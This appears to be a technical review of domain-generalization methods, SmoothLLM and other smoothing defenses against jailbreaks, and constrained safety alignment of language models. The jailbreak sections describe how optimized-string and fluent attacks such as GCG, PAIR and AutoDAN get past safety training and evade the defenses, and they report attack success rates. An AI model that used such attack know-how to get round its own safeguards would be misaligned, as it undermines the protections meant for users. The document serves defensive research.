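The paper bounds the duality gap in terms of the margin, the richness of the networks and the number of samples. The bound has no term for the number of training environments, and it compares only optimal values. A network could therefore reach the optimal value and still change its predictions in an environment absent from the training data.

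The algorithm also weakens the constraint by enforcing invariance on average over the generated changes, although the theory requires it in every environment. It draws a random code for each image and uses one dual variable for the average divergence, instead of one for every environment. If 5% of codes cause a divergence of 0.5 and the rest cause none, the average is 0.025, which satisfies the constraint at the margin used in one of the experiments.

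Robey and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Camelyon17 has about 400,000 images of possibly cancerous tissue from different hospitals, and FMoW has about 500,000 aerial images labelled by land use. The baselines were ordinary training on the pooled data and three methods designed for new environments. IRM looks for features with a stable relation to the label, ARM learns to adapt to new environments, and CORAL aligns feature statistics across environments.

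| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 73.3% | 51.3% |
| IRM | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| ARM | 62.1% | 47.9% |
| CORAL | 59.2% | 49.6% |
| Model-based | 94.8% | 52.3% |

The difference between the two gains, 21.5 points and 1 point, fits the main objection to the method, which is that it can only teach invariance to changes that G produces. Images from different hospitals differ largely in colour and brightness, which MUNIT reproduced well. Replacing MUNIT with standard random changes of brightness and colour worked almost as well on Camelyon17. The paper acknowledges that a model learned from the training environments can't be expected to capture everything that varies in unseen ones.

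On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, the method averaged 85.6% accuracy and pooled training 83.0%. The method was 10.4 points better than pooled training on sketches but 2.6 points worse on paintings. The average gain also depends on how the experimenter selects the final network. Both averages come from selection on a held-out environment. When the experimenter instead selects on held-out images from the training environments, pooled training averages 85.5%.

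ColoredMNIST, in which digit colour is a misleading clue to the label, violates the assumption because the label influences the colour. The method still averaged 68.5% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for pooled training and a ceiling of 75%, because MUNIT happened to recolour the digits. With a fixed penalty weight, the method averaged 58.1%. The dual update looks more useful here than it did in DALE, but the fixed weight left the constraint violated, so a larger weight might have matched the dual update's accuracy.

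### Low risk in most environments

A worst case over all possible hospitals is often too strict, for the same reason as a worst case over all perturbations. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treated environments as random draws from a distribution and asked for low risk in most of them. If R_e(f) is the average loss of classifier f in environment e, the α-quantile of its risk is the solution of

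min t subject to P_e[ R_e(f) ≤ t ] ≥ α

Quantile risk minimization chooses the classifier with the smallest α-quantile of risk across environments. If α = 0.9 and this quantile is 0.4, the classifier's risk is at most 0.4 in at least 90% of environments.

This quantile is the ρ-essential supremum from probabilistic robustness, with α = 1 − ρ and environments in place of perturbations. However, it first averages over the inputs within each environment, whereas probabilistic robustness checks each input separately. A classifier could therefore have a low quantile and still fail on the same small group of patients in every hospital.

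*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares two classifiers to show that the choice of objective matters. One has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and the other has an error of 0 in half of the environments and 0.5 in the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, while minimizing the α-quantile of error selects the first for any α above one half.

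The learner has to estimate the quantile from the training environments. Suppose a classifier's risks in five hospitals are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.40 and the standard deviation σ is 0.235. Eastwood and colleagues considered two smoothed estimates. The first fits a Gaussian to the risks, which gives 0.40 + Φ⁻¹(α)σ. The second centers a Gaussian of width (4/(3 × 5))^0.2 · σ = 0.18 on each risk and takes the quantile of the mixture.

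| α | Unsmoothed | One Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

At α = 0.8, the unsmoothed quantile favors this classifier over one whose risk is 0.5 in every hospital, but both smoothed versions favor the constant-risk classifier. Smoothing accounts for hospitals with higher risk than any in the training data, and it makes the quantile suitable for gradient descent. The training method for probabilistic robustness had replaced the quantile with CVaR instead of smoothing it.

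The allowance can be too large. If the fifth risk is 0.45 instead of 0.8, the first classifier is better in all five hospitals, but the Gaussian estimate at α = 0.97 is still lower for the second, at 0.50 against 0.51. As α approaches 1, the method favors predictors with equal risks in all environments. Under further conditions on the data, such a predictor relies only on the causes of the label, which is useful if other correlations will change.

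The main experiment used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs of 182 species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table shows the cross-entropy at different quantiles of the test cameras:

| Method | Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
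| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training at α = 0.9 lowered the 0.9 quantile by a third compared with pooled training. But it also gave a lower 0.5 quantile than training at α = 0.5 and a lower 0.75 quantile than training at α = 0.75, so α did not select a quantile as precisely as the theory suggests. The average improved too, which is unexpected for a method that gives up average performance to protect the tail. Eastwood and colleagues noted that 48 cameras are few and may differ systematically from the training cameras. Quantile training also started from a network produced by pooled training, so the extra training may have helped.

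As expected, training at α = 0.99 on a dataset of molecules cut the highest risk across 43,793 test environments from 16.04 to 7.16 but raised the average risk from 0.051 to 0.053.

### Too few environments to estimate a quantile

A learner can draw any number of random perturbations of an image, but each new environment requires data from another source, such as a hospital or camera. With five training environments, there is a 59% chance that none belongs to the worst 10%. It takes 29 environments to have a 95% chance of including at least one from that group. Smoothing compensates for the missing data by assuming a shape for the tail.

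The paper's own guarantee requires far more environments. Even without its terms for smoothing error and the complexity of the classifiers, bounding the error in α by 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes more than 32,000. Such bounds are usually loose, but of the paper's datasets, only the molecular one has that many environments. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledged that α has a less precise meaning when there are few environments. In their ColoredMNIST experiment, which had two training environments, they tried values of α up to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No data could support a probability that close to 1, and in the Gaussian formula this α only multiplies the standard deviation by about 45.

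The environments must also be independent draws from the distribution that the classifier will face. This is rarely true of hospitals, because they share suppliers and funders. The paper suggests collecting data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying a system nationally. If a classifier fixed in advance meets its target in 90% of all hospitals, the share measured in a sample of 100 would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 13 in a sample of five.

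### Comparisons with ordinary training

On five standard image datasets with four or six environments each, quantile training averaged 64.1%, pooled training 63.3% and CORAL 64.6%. Small differences like these are typical of the field. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the field turned its attention to rigorous evaluation because of the finding that carefully tuned pooled training matches or beats prominent specialized methods. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern in motion-sensor data. No alternative training objective significantly beat pooled training in either of its two test settings (the largest gain was 0.8 points), and several were significantly worse in one of them.

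These comparisons use average accuracy, so they don't test whether a method protects accuracy in the worst environments, which is the purpose of quantile training. But they weaken the case for using a specialized objective when the goal is average accuracy.

Better pretrained networks have since raised accuracy on PACS more than either of the group's methods did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 94.98% for pooled training of a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned web images. Model-based training had reached 85.6% and quantile training 86.5%. CLIP's training data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so these styles may no longer count as unseen environments.

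## SmoothLLM: a jailbreak defense by random perturbation

In 2023 the group turned to jailbreaks, prompts that get past a language model's safety training. Some jailbreaks are fluent text, such as a story that puts the request in a fictional setting. Others attach an odd-looking string of characters that a computer search has optimized against a particular model. Changing a few characters in such a string often stops it from working. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) built a defense on this observation in *SmoothLLM*, borrowing the idea of a vote over noisy copies of the input from randomized smoothing for images.

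### Perturb, query and vote

SmoothLLM is a wrapper around an existing model:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a share q of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Send each copy to the model, and have a judge mark each response as harmful or harmless.
4. Take the majority verdict, with a tie counting as harmless, and return one of the responses that agree with it.

SmoothLLM can change a prompt by inserting extra characters, swapping existing characters for random ones, or overwriting a continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere because the defender doesn't know whether or where the prompt contains an optimized string. The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights, so it also works for models available only through a company's interface.

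The simplest judge looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and marks a response as harmful if it finds none. It therefore also marks good answers to innocent questions as harmful. The user still gets a good answer, because the majority verdict is then "harmful" and the wrapper returns one of the answers marked this way.

### The certificate

Let α be the probability that the response to one perturbed copy of a jailbreak is harmless. The copies are independent, so the number of harmless responses has a binomial distribution. The defense succeeds when at least half of the responses are harmless, which happens with probability

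Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10, the defense fails only if four or fewer responses are harmless. It therefore succeeds about 99.4% of the time if α = 0.8, but only about 37% of the time if α = 0.4.

| Copies N | Success if α = 0.8 | Success if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |
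| 10 | 99.4% | 37% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 24% |

Using a large number of copies helps only if α is above one half. But two copies do better than one even at α = 0.4, because a tie counts as harmless.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that the optimized string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the string's characters are changed, no matter which ones. Then α is the probability that a random perturbation changes at least k characters of the string.

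Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which the last m_S form the string. A swap perturbation picks M = ⌊qm⌋ positions, and the probability that exactly i of them fall in the string is

P(i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

Each swap draws a character from an alphabet of 100, so it leaves the old character in place 1% of the time. α is the sum, over every i from k upward, of P(i) times the probability that at least k of the i characters change.

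The prompts that Robey and colleagues used against Llama-2 had 168 characters on average, including a string of about 96. For a prompt of this length and N = 10, the formulas give:

| k | α, q = 5% | Success, q = 5% | α, q = 10% | Success, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.514 | 66% | 0.992 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.009 | under 0.1% | 0.795 | 99.3% |

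The guarantee is very sensitive to k. At q = 5% the defense selects eight characters to replace, so it stops an 8-unstable string only if all eight are in the string and each is replaced by a different character.

The published formula for P(i) should have C(m_S, i) instead of C(M, i). If the last two characters of a three-character prompt form the string, one random position falls in the string with probability 2/3, but the published formula gives 1/3. When M is smaller than m_S, as in these examples, the mistake makes α too small, so the formula understates the protection.

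The definition of k-instability covers only changes to the string, but SmoothLLM also changes the harmful request. The proof therefore also requires the assumption that changes to the request never affect whether the attack works. Without it, the formula for α is not exact.

The certificate is also weaker than Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images, which covers every perturbation within a radius. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only strings with the assumed fragility, and nobody can measure k for a string that an attacker hasn't yet found.

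A guarantee without this assumption is possible, but it covers only small changes. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors that label prompts as harmful or safe. They smoothed each detector by randomly replacing tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. Their bound uses only the noise distribution and the detector's average output under that noise. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the bound covered any change to an average of 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only a suffix, the average for a detector based on Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens. An attack that changes 20 tokens exceeds both averages.

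### The original experiments

The main experiments used two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. GCG, an attack that uses optimized strings, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama-2 when the models had no defense. SmoothLLM with swap perturbations and more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. It also reduced the success rates of two other attacks based on optimized strings, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to close to zero.

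The paper's summary chart shows the best of 30 combinations of N and q for each model, apparently selected on the same attacks that it reports. A separate comparison on 100 harmful requests fixed N = 10 and q = 5%. It included PAIR, an attack from the same group that produces fluent prompts, and a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts that a language model finds improbable. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

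| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM did no better than the filter against optimized strings, and the filter needs no extra copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM did do better against fluent prompts, which the theory doesn't cover, but almost half of those attacks still worked on Vicuna.

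A single extra query gave much of the benefit. With N = 2 copies and q = 10%, swap perturbations lowered GCG's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama-2. Under the published voting rule, an attack on two copies succeeds only if both responses are harmful, so a single perturbed copy must have produced a harmful response between 14% and 37% of the time on Vicuna. Yet the paper reports a success rate below 1% after swapping 10% of the characters in the attack string alone. The judge may explain part of the difference. When the noise also garbled the request, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and a judge that looks only for refusal phrases counts that as a jailbreak.

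The noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 20 copies with 5% patch perturbations lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Swaps, which worked best against GCG on Vicuna, lowered accuracy further, to 64.3% and 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, 5% swaps lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 33.8% to 24.8% and Vicuna's from 33.1% to 23.2%, about what guessing would give. Robey and colleagues nevertheless described the OpenBookQA scores as particularly close to those of the undefended models.

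They proposed a variant to reduce this loss. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak if any of the N responses contains a refusal, and it sometimes answers the original prompt instead of a perturbed copy. It matched the undefended models on a benchmark of precise instructions and was about as robust as the standard version. As published, though, the variant answers the original prompt when the verdict is "harmless", which would release the harmful answer to every jailbreak that the vote had caught. The reported results make sense only if the rule is reversed.

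SmoothLLM queries the model N times for each prompt, although a server can process the copies together. A prompt to Vicuna took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Robey and colleagues pointed out that GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one string. This comparison somewhat understates the defense's relative overhead, because the defender must run extra copies of every prompt, including harmless ones, while an attacker can reuse a string.

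### Rewriting prompts instead of corrupting them

Changing characters does little to stop a jailbreak that works through its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), by Ji, Hou and colleagues including Robey, Pappas and Hassani, keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random noise with rewriting. The model itself rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing or reformatting.

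The best rewrite depends on the prompt. Correcting the spelling removes much of an optimized string but leaves a fluent jailbreak almost unchanged. A summary can drop the fictional setting that made a jailbreak work, but it can also drop details that an innocent user cares about. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites, giving it a higher reward when the language model refused jailbreaks and answered ordinary prompts correctly. The trained network tended to choose summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and spelling and tense changes for ordinary prompts.

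The next table gives results for Vicuna on 50 harmful requests, using jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model. AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces fluent prompts. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains. The last two columns show what share of precise instructions the model followed and how often a judge preferred its answers to an older model's.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | Answers preferred |
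|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| Summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

The learned choice cut the success of fluent jailbreaks to less than half of what SmoothLLM allowed, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Using summaries alone was nearly as robust, so the main benefit of learning was that it left ordinary prompts mostly intact. The network's training data included GCG and PAIR prompts and other items from the same instruction benchmark. The network also did well on AutoDAN and the preference test, which were not in its training data. With 50 requests, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

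The improvement on ordinary tasks was smaller for Llama-2, which followed 31.1% of instructions with the learned choice and 44.7% without a defense. Rewriting also takes more computation than adding noise, because the model must process each copy once to rewrite it and again to answer it. Ji and colleagues acknowledged this and added that the defense depends heavily on the underlying model.

They also found that optimized strings may have more meaning than they appear to. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts containing such strings, 83 of the paraphrases turned the string into a readable instruction, such as a request for a particular format or tone. Human evaluators then saw one of the model's responses and two paraphrases, and 74% of the time they picked the paraphrase of the prompt that had produced the response (guessing would give 50%). If a string carries meaning for the model, a faithful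 paraphrase could preserve the attack, and semantic smoothing has no certificate that rules this out.

### Allowing some perturbed attacks to succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. If the assumption held, an attack's success rate would fall to zero once enough characters had changed. They found instead that it declined exponentially and leveled off above zero. For GCG strings on Llama-2 with i swapped characters, the fitted curve was

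0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

The curve gives a success rate of 5.8% after five changes and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. A string probably depends on a few critical characters, so each further random change is less likely to be the one that breaks it. The success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts generally declined more slowly and leveled off higher.

They therefore defined a string as (k, ε)-unstable if a perturbed copy with at least k changed characters still produces a harmful response with probability at most ε. Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation size. To bound α, let X be the number of perturbed positions that fall in the string. If X is at least k, the response is harmless with probability at least 1 − ε. If X is smaller, the bound assumes that the attack always works. Together these give

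α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k)

where the probability comes from the correct version of P(i). Setting ε = 0 brings back the original condition that k changes always stop the attack.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, a developer accepts ε = 5%, and the fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character string, q = 10% perturbs 24 positions. At least six of them fall in the string with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. This bound does not account for swaps that leave a character unchanged, but correcting for them lowers it only to 0.927. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggested N = 10 to reach a success probability of 95%, but by the binomial formula two copies give 99.5% and ten give more than 99.99%.

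These last figures are too optimistic if some strings are more fragile than others. The binomial formula requires the value of ε for the particular string under attack, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every perturbation and the rest survive none. The average success rate of perturbed attacks is then 5%, but no number of copies will stop more than 95% of the strings. Measuring each string's success rate separately would show how close real attacks come to this case.

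The type of perturbation also matters. For patches on Llama-2, the fitted success rate levels off at 4.3%, and it falls below 5% only after 28 changes. With q = 10%, a 240-character prompt gets a 24-character patch, so in this example no value of k would meet the 5% requirement. Kumarappan and Mehrotra noted that developers would have to refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. They also noted that their own analysis assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense.

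### Tests on newer models and attacks

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two kinds of smoothing. Their method adds random noise to each copy of the prompt, then rewrites it into normal text before the model answers. Robey and colleagues had suggested repairing the perturbed copies as future work. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest model in the comparison. The last two rows use learned rewriting. AutoDAN-Turbo is a stronger attack that uses fluent prompts.

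| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Noise, then rewriting | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halved the share of instructions the model followed and stopped few of the fluent attacks. It also did much worse against GCG than in 2023, when it left less than 1% of such attacks working on Vicuna and Llama-2. The combined method did best in every column but still let through more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts.

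Lin and colleagues also derived a condition on α that applies to any smoothing defense. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For N = 10 and ε = 5%, this requires α to be at least 0.887. They described the bound as tight, but the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. They then argued that rewriting helps by increasing the "Lipschitz constant" of α as a function of q. Their argument needs α to rise at a minimum rate as q increases, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast α can change, so a large one doesn't guarantee any increase. The case for rewriting therefore rests on the experiments.

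Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report the least favorable results in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with and without a defense. None of the prompts targeted a particular defense. SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% swaps, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
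|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

Pratap and colleagues explained the failure through k-instability. In a fluent jailbreak, the whole prompt carries the attack, and its meaning stays clear after a tenth of its characters are changed, so k is larger than the number of characters the defense changes. Semantic smoothing also fails, because its rewrites preserve the prompt's meaning and therefore the attack.

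They suggested that noise made Phi-4 less safe by disturbing the wording that the model had learned to refuse. If so, changes to the request affect whether an attack works, which the proof of SmoothLLM's certificate rules out. The evidence for this harm is modest. The increase from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, but it was the largest of 30 comparisons between a model with and without a defense, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. Across all six models, 80 of 600 attacks succeeded without a defense and 91 of 600 with SmoothLLM, a difference well within sampling error. The results are stronger evidence that smoothing gave no overall protection against these prompts than that it made models less safe.

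Tests with attacks adapted to smoothing defenses have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues warn that randomness can hinder an attacker's search without making a model truly robust.

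## Constrained alignment, and what language model work took from the earlier theory

Constrained alignment changes the language model itself, whereas smoothing defenses change only its input. It uses the budgets and dual variables that Chamon and Ribeiro had studied for other learning problems. The developer sets a minimum level of safety and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while meeting it.

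### Helpfulness with a safety floor

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a model's answers more helpful. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly on the reward model. One reward can't easily represent goals that conflict, such as answering every question fully and refusing dangerous requests. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues, including Dobriban and Hassani, therefore used two learned scores, r for helpfulness and g for safety.

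Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the original model. The problem is

max_π E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E_π[g] − E_ref[g] ≥ b

The averages run over prompts and answers. The margin b is the required gain in average safety, and β, which is unrelated to the weight in TRADES, sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is too small, training can exploit flaws in the scores. One model trained for safety alone with β = 0.01 began a reply with "I how to to suggest".

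Writing h for g − E_ref[g] − b turns the constraint into E_π[h] ≥ 0, and the Lagrangian is

E_π[r + νh] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For a fixed dual variable ν, the best policy has a formula:

π_ν(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^((r + νh)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of e^((r + νh)/β) over the original model's answers to x, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms, which gives r + νh = β ln(π_ν/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves

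β · E_x[ln Z(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ν)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when π = π_ν. The maximum is therefore D(ν) = β · E_x[ln Z(x)].

The original problem is a maximization, so D(ν) is an upper bound on its value, and the dual problem is to minimize D over ν ≥ 0. The original problem is also convex, because its unknowns are probabilities instead of network weights and a mixture of two policies is also a policy. So there is no duality gap if some policy exceeds the margin.

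### Finding the dual variable before training

Suppose the original model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. The full answer has r = 1 and g = 0, and the careful answer has r = 0 and g = 1. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the careful answer must have a probability of at least 0.7.

| ν | Probability of careful answer | Change in safety | D(ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.620 |
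| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.300 |
| 1.85 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.88 | +0.38 | 0.334 |

D is lowest at ν = 1.85, where the policy meets the constraint exactly. That policy has an average helpfulness of 0.3 and a drift penalty of 0.082, so its objective is also 0.218. Maximizing helpfulness alone, with ν = 0, would have made the model less safe than it was.

The slope of D is E[h] under π_ν. A developer can estimate it without training a model, by weighting each of the original model's answers in proportion to e^((r + νg)/β). Huang and colleagues therefore generate and score a set of answers once, minimize D, and then train the language model once on the combined score r + νg. Earlier primal-dual methods had to update the language model every time they changed ν.

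The curvature of D is the variance of g under π_ν, averaged over prompts and divided by β, so D is convex and gradient descent finds its minimum. The paper bounds this curvature by G/β when safety scores are at most G in absolute value. The variance can be as large as G², so the bound should be G²/β.

For the single training run, the first version of the method, MoCAN, randomly picks a winner from each pair of answers, with odds set by their combined scores. An answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favor the winners, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The second version, PECAN, is for developers who have human comparisons but no score models. It first trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses the change in an answer's log-probability from the original model to each trained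 model as a score.

### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that gives both harmless and unsafe answers. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 27,000 comparisons for training and 3,000 for testing. The scores came from existing helpfulness and safety models. They calculated ν from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with β = 0.1, and then measured how much the average safety score had changed after training:

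| ν | Predicted change | Measured change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight intervals include the prediction, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At ν = 0.75, the distributions of both safety and helpfulness scores moved upward. Larger values of ν tended to make the model safer but less helpful.

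They also used GPT-4-turbo to compare the new models' answers with the original's. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods compared. The others included DPO on a single goal and a model from Safe RLHF, an earlier project that used primal-dual training. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, partly because its log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the score models did.

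Training took about 15 hours per model on one graphics processor. The paper estimates that this is at least 25% less time than earlier constrained methods take, based on a published run of 20 hours on a faster processor. The runs used different setups, so the estimate is rough.

Calculating ν requires many answers per prompt. The estimate stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers to each, especially for large margins. The calculation reweights the sampled answers, so it can't account for an answer that was never sampled. If the original model gives a very safe answer once in 1,000 times, there is an 88% chance that 128 samples will miss it. The calculation then underestimates how much safety a given ν will produce, so the resulting ν is too large.

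### Imperfect scores and rare failures

The same safety model helped choose ν, label the training pairs and measure the result. The close match therefore shows that the dual calculation works, but not that a higher score means less harm. GPT-4-turbo provided a separate check, though it is also an imperfect judge.

Huang and colleagues proved that errors in the score models reduce the objective and the safety gain by at most an amount proportional to those errors. But the theorem measures the errors on answers from the original model, and training changes which answers are common. Suppose all answers to a prompt are equally helpful, but the reward model overrates one of them by a point, and the original model gives that answer one time in 10,000. By the theorem's definition, the reward model's typical error is only 0.014. With β = 0.1 and no active constraint, the optimal policy multiplies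 the odds of the overrated answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it gives that answer 69% of the time. The theorem doesn't state the constant of proportionality, which must be large in cases like this.

The constraint also covers only average safety. A model that gains 3 points on 99% of prompts and loses 10 on the rest has an average gain of 2.87, which satisfies a margin of 2.8. Limiting the CVaR of harm, which is the average harm over the worst share ρ of cases, would address this. For a fixed α, the formula for CVaR is an average over prompts and answers, so it can replace the constraint on g, and the developer would only have to add a search over α. Huang and colleagues didn't try this, and their experiments used a single constraint.

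The constraint also does not protect against jailbreaks, because it averages over prompts from a dataset, while an attacker looks for the prompt on which the model does worst.

An appendix suggests using the method to raise the reward of the worst-off group of users, and claims that the optimal weights always fall on a single group. This is false in general. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and one group likes only the first answer while the other likes only the second. The fairest policy still gives both answers equally often, which corresponds to equal weights on the two groups.

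### From one training run to several, or none

Training the model only once assumes that the network can represent the ideal distribution π_ν. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) objects that a real network may be unable to. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025), by Ribeiro, Osbert Bastani, Dongsheng Ding and others, returned to alternating updates of the model and ν, so that each update of ν reflects what the trained network actually does. Its theory includes an error term for the network's limited richness, like the α in Chamon and Ribeiro's bound.

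In that paper's experiments, one-shot training fell short of small safety thresholds and overshot large ones. The 2024 measurements don't show this pattern. At the largest margin, for example, the measured interval lies at or below the prediction.

Alternating requires nearly complete training of the model for each update of ν. The 2026 paper therefore updates the model and ν together in small, "optimistic" steps. An optimistic step typically uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which damps oscillation. For example, if one player chooses x to minimize the product xν and the other chooses ν to maximize it, plain simultaneous steps spiral away from the solution at zero, while small optimistic steps spiral towards it.

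Other methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities while the model generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) notes that solving for the dual variables iteratively takes too much computation at that stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a closed-form dual function with a single unknown and the same kind of exponential reweighting as the 2024 method.

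### Which earlier ideas reappear

Robey's thesis presents the earlier theory and the jailbreak work as parts of one subject, robustness. This shows a common aim, but it doesn't establish that the jailbreak methods came from the earlier theory. The evidence differs from idea to idea:

| Earlier idea | Related language model work | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and dual variables | Constrained alignment | Stated by the authors |
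| Vote over random perturbations | SmoothLLM | Stated, but the credit goes to randomized smoothing |
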